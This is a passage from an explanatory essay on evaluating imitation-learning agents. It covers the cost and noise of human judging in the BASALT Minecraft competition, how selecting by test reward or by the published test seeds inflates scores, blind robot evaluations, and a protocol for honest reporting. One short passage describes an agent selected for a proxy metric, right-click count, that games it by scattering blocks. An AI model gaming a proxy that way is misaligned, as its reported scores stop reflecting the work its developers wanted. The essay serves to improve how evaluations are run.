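Human verdicts could separate good agents from bad ones but could not reliably rank close competitors. The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. A score on one task was typically uncertain by about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, the average would still be uncertain by up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third place. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have put the top three in a different order.

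The 2021 competition also had a public leaderboard based on participants' comparisons of one another's agents. It received too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. A team that used it to select an agent would have been choosing mostly on noise.

For 2022, the organisers hired judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Judges had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each verdict in writing. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. Two human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best team 0.73, the behavioural cloning baseline −0.32 and a random agent −1.35. Draws were much less common than in 2021, although Milani and colleagues caution that the change of judges may explain this.

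*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that this judging cost $14,849 in total for 17 agents, including the human players and the random agent. That is about $870 per agent, compared with the $100 per submission planned in 2021. At that rate, scoring 100 combinations of hyperparameters would cost about $87,000.

The scores also depend on which agents are compared, so a 0.67 from 2021 can't be compared with a 0.73 from 2022. And they don't measure imitation learning alone, because BASALT allows any method. The winning team in 2022 combined trained image detectors with hand-written scripts. Another team won a research prize for a method that learns from demonstrations and human preferences, but its score of −0.36 was slightly below the baseline's.

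### How selection could creep back in

The organisers enforced the ban on simulator data by reading the leading teams' training code and running it again. This would catch a program that reads the game's internals during training, but it could miss a team's earlier use of them. Suppose a team uses the agent's exact position to measure how often each of 100 agents reaches a cave, picks the best learning rate and writes only that number into the code it submits. The code would follow the rules, and running it again would produce a similar agent. Outside the competition, no organisers check the code, so a paper's result depends on its authors following the rules.

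BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, also makes it possible to select agents by their test results. It contains the 3,049 verdicts from 2022 and the videos behind them, so researchers can compare a new agent with the 17 old ones without paying for all the judging again. Milani and colleagues call it a preliminary leaderboard and require human judges for the final results. But they also publish the seeds of the test worlds, 11 for each task, and don't plan to add more data. Anyone can generate those worlds and watch an agent in them as often as they like. If researchers keep whichever version does best there, the scores could rise without the agents getting better at finding caves in other worlds.

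Researchers could also use the verdicts to train a program that predicts which agent a judge would prefer. Milani and colleagues encourage this as a way to get quick feedback during development. Shah told readers of his newsletter that BASALT had avoided automated evaluation because anything that scores agents automatically can also serve as a reward function. A team could use such a program to rank thousands of checkpoints. If the same program produced the published scores, the benchmark would have a test reward again. If people judged the final agents instead, the program would be a proxy metric, and its mistakes would count against the team that relied on it.

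Milani and colleagues warn that simpler proxies are easy to exploit. For example, the number of right-clicks roughly measures how many blocks an agent places, but an agent selected for right-clicks might just scatter blocks around the village.

Testing on new worlds would fix part of this problem with little effort. Researchers could use the 11 published seeds for development and generate new ones for the final test. They would also need new judgments of the old agents, since the stored videos show only the old worlds.

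### Blind tests on physical robots

Some recent robot evaluations also make it harder to tune for the test. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven institutions compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. The evaluators choose the tasks and places themselves, so developers have no fixed set of tasks to tune on. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that the ranking from 612 such comparisons agreed better with an exhaustive evaluation than rankings from a fixed test at a single site did. However, all the comparisons used one type of robot arm, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

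The same survey summarises guidelines for testing robots. Researchers should write down what counts as success before the first run, have someone else score the runs, mix the policies within one session without revealing which is which, and report counts instead of percentages. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* follows a similar procedure. Its evaluators set up one starting position, ran every policy from it in random order without knowing which was which, then moved on to the next position. They also answered fixed questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

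In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), the experimenters compared five policies on 28 matched arrangements of objects, with three trials each. Before scoring, they dropped five other arrangements because they couldn't reproduce them reliably. If they had dropped these after seeing the scores, readers could suspect them of removing the arrangements on which their method did badly.

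Blind scoring prevents evaluators from favouring a policy they hope will win, but it doesn't reduce selection bias, because the best of 20 blind scores still overestimates the selected policy's true performance on average.

*Mulligan* (2026) uses a policy's performance to decide which new data to collect. Its usual evaluation runs help choose the starting positions for the next round, so they are part of the selection. To keep the final test out of selection on a cable-routing task, the experimenters waited until they had finished collecting data, then tested all 15 policies together from starting positions that had not been used in collection or earlier tests.

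### A protocol for benchmarks that keep their reward

Human judging is too expensive for most research, so simulated benchmarks will keep their reward functions. Researchers who use these benchmarks can still limit how much selecting by test reward inflates their results.

The most effective change is to tune on some tasks and test on others. With the nine tasks that Hussenot and colleagues used, for instance, a researcher could tune on the five locomotion tasks, fix the settings, and only then run the four hand tasks. The published scores would no longer depend on settings fitted to the test tasks, and they could be much lower, as the earlier results on borrowed settings suggest. They might still be too optimistic for a user with a very different task, because tasks in one benchmark often share a simulator and a style of reward. And if hundreds of papers report on the same four test tasks,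 the methods that become popular will partly be those that happen to suit those tasks.

Researchers should fix the selection rule before anyone sees the test scores. For example, they could decide to train for one million steps and report the final checkpoint. This prevents them from trying several rules and reporting the most flattering one. The choice of rule can make a large difference, as it did in the *Diffusion Policy* results. A dated public record of the rule would also help, because readers could check when it was fixed. However, a fixed rule can still rely on the test reward. Researchers could commit in advance to keeping the checkpoint with the highest return, but a user without a reward can't follow that rule.

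Papers should state every use of the reward, including in choosing demonstrations, hyperparameters, checkpoints and seeds, or in designing a proxy metric. They should also report how many scored rollouts each choice took. Disclosure shows readers what they would need to reproduce a score, though it doesn't lower an inflated one. Disclosure will often be incomplete because of settings inherited from earlier papers. When the selection signal is a person's judgement of success, the conditions for using success labels also apply.

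The number of configurations tried lets readers estimate the effect of luck from the expected maximum, as in the walker example. It is more useful still to publish all the scores. Sort N scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. The expected best of B configurations, drawn at random with replacement, is

E[best of B] = Σ vᵢ [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B]

With three settings that score 2,000, 2,500 and 3,400, the formula gives 2,633 for B = 1 and 2,944 for B = 2. A user who picks one setting at random can expect 2,633, while a table of best results would show only 3,400. The formula treats each score as exact, so noisy scores still make the figures for larger B too high. Readers also can't correct for trial runs that the researcher didn't count.

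Retraining the chosen configuration with fresh seeds removes the part of the gain that came from lucky runs, provided that the researcher reports the new scores whatever they are. The new scores still include any real improvement from selecting by test reward, which a user without access to that reward couldn't have found.

To measure that part, researchers can select twice from the same candidates, once by reward and once by a proxy metric, and report both results. The difference shows how much the method gains from access to the reward. They have to choose the proxy in advance, because picking whichever proxy gives the best return would be another way of selecting by reward. A poor proxy can make a good method look bad, and a method that directly minimises the proxy may have an unfair advantage. For demonstrations, even a plausible proxy can fail badly. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not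 Help* (Bedi, 2026) cites earlier work in which the measure that best detected a defect in recordings was the worst at choosing which recordings to train on. Scoring each phase of a task with its own measure did not solve the problem.

The researcher with 30 walker demonstrations could report her search as follows. The figures are again invented, and those for new seeds are averages over 100 training runs.

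| Item | Her report |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 30 removals, one training each |
| Reward used for selection | 1,500 rollouts |
| Rule, fixed in advance | Highest average return over 50 rollouts |
| Best score during the search | 3,440 |
| That removal, new seeds | 3,061 |
| Removal chosen by action error, new seeds | 3,005 |
| All 30 demonstrations, new seeds | 3,000 |

Of the 440 points she first measured, 379 were luck. Another 56 were real, but she needed the reward to find them. A user without the reward could get only the remaining 5, which are well within the noise because each average has a standard error of 20.

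This protocol depends on honest reporting. Benchmark organisers could rely less on honesty if they accepted training code instead of trained agents, and ran the code on new demonstrations of tasks the researchers had never seen. An instruction in the code to delete a particular demonstration would then be useless, and a learning rate tuned to one task would have to work on another. BASALT's organisers did part of this by retraining the leading agents, but only to catch cheating, and they chose the winners by the scores of the submitted agents. Scoring the retrained agents would cost more because the organisers would have to pay for every entrant's training. In 2021, BASALT's organisers allowed up to four days of computing for each team they checked.
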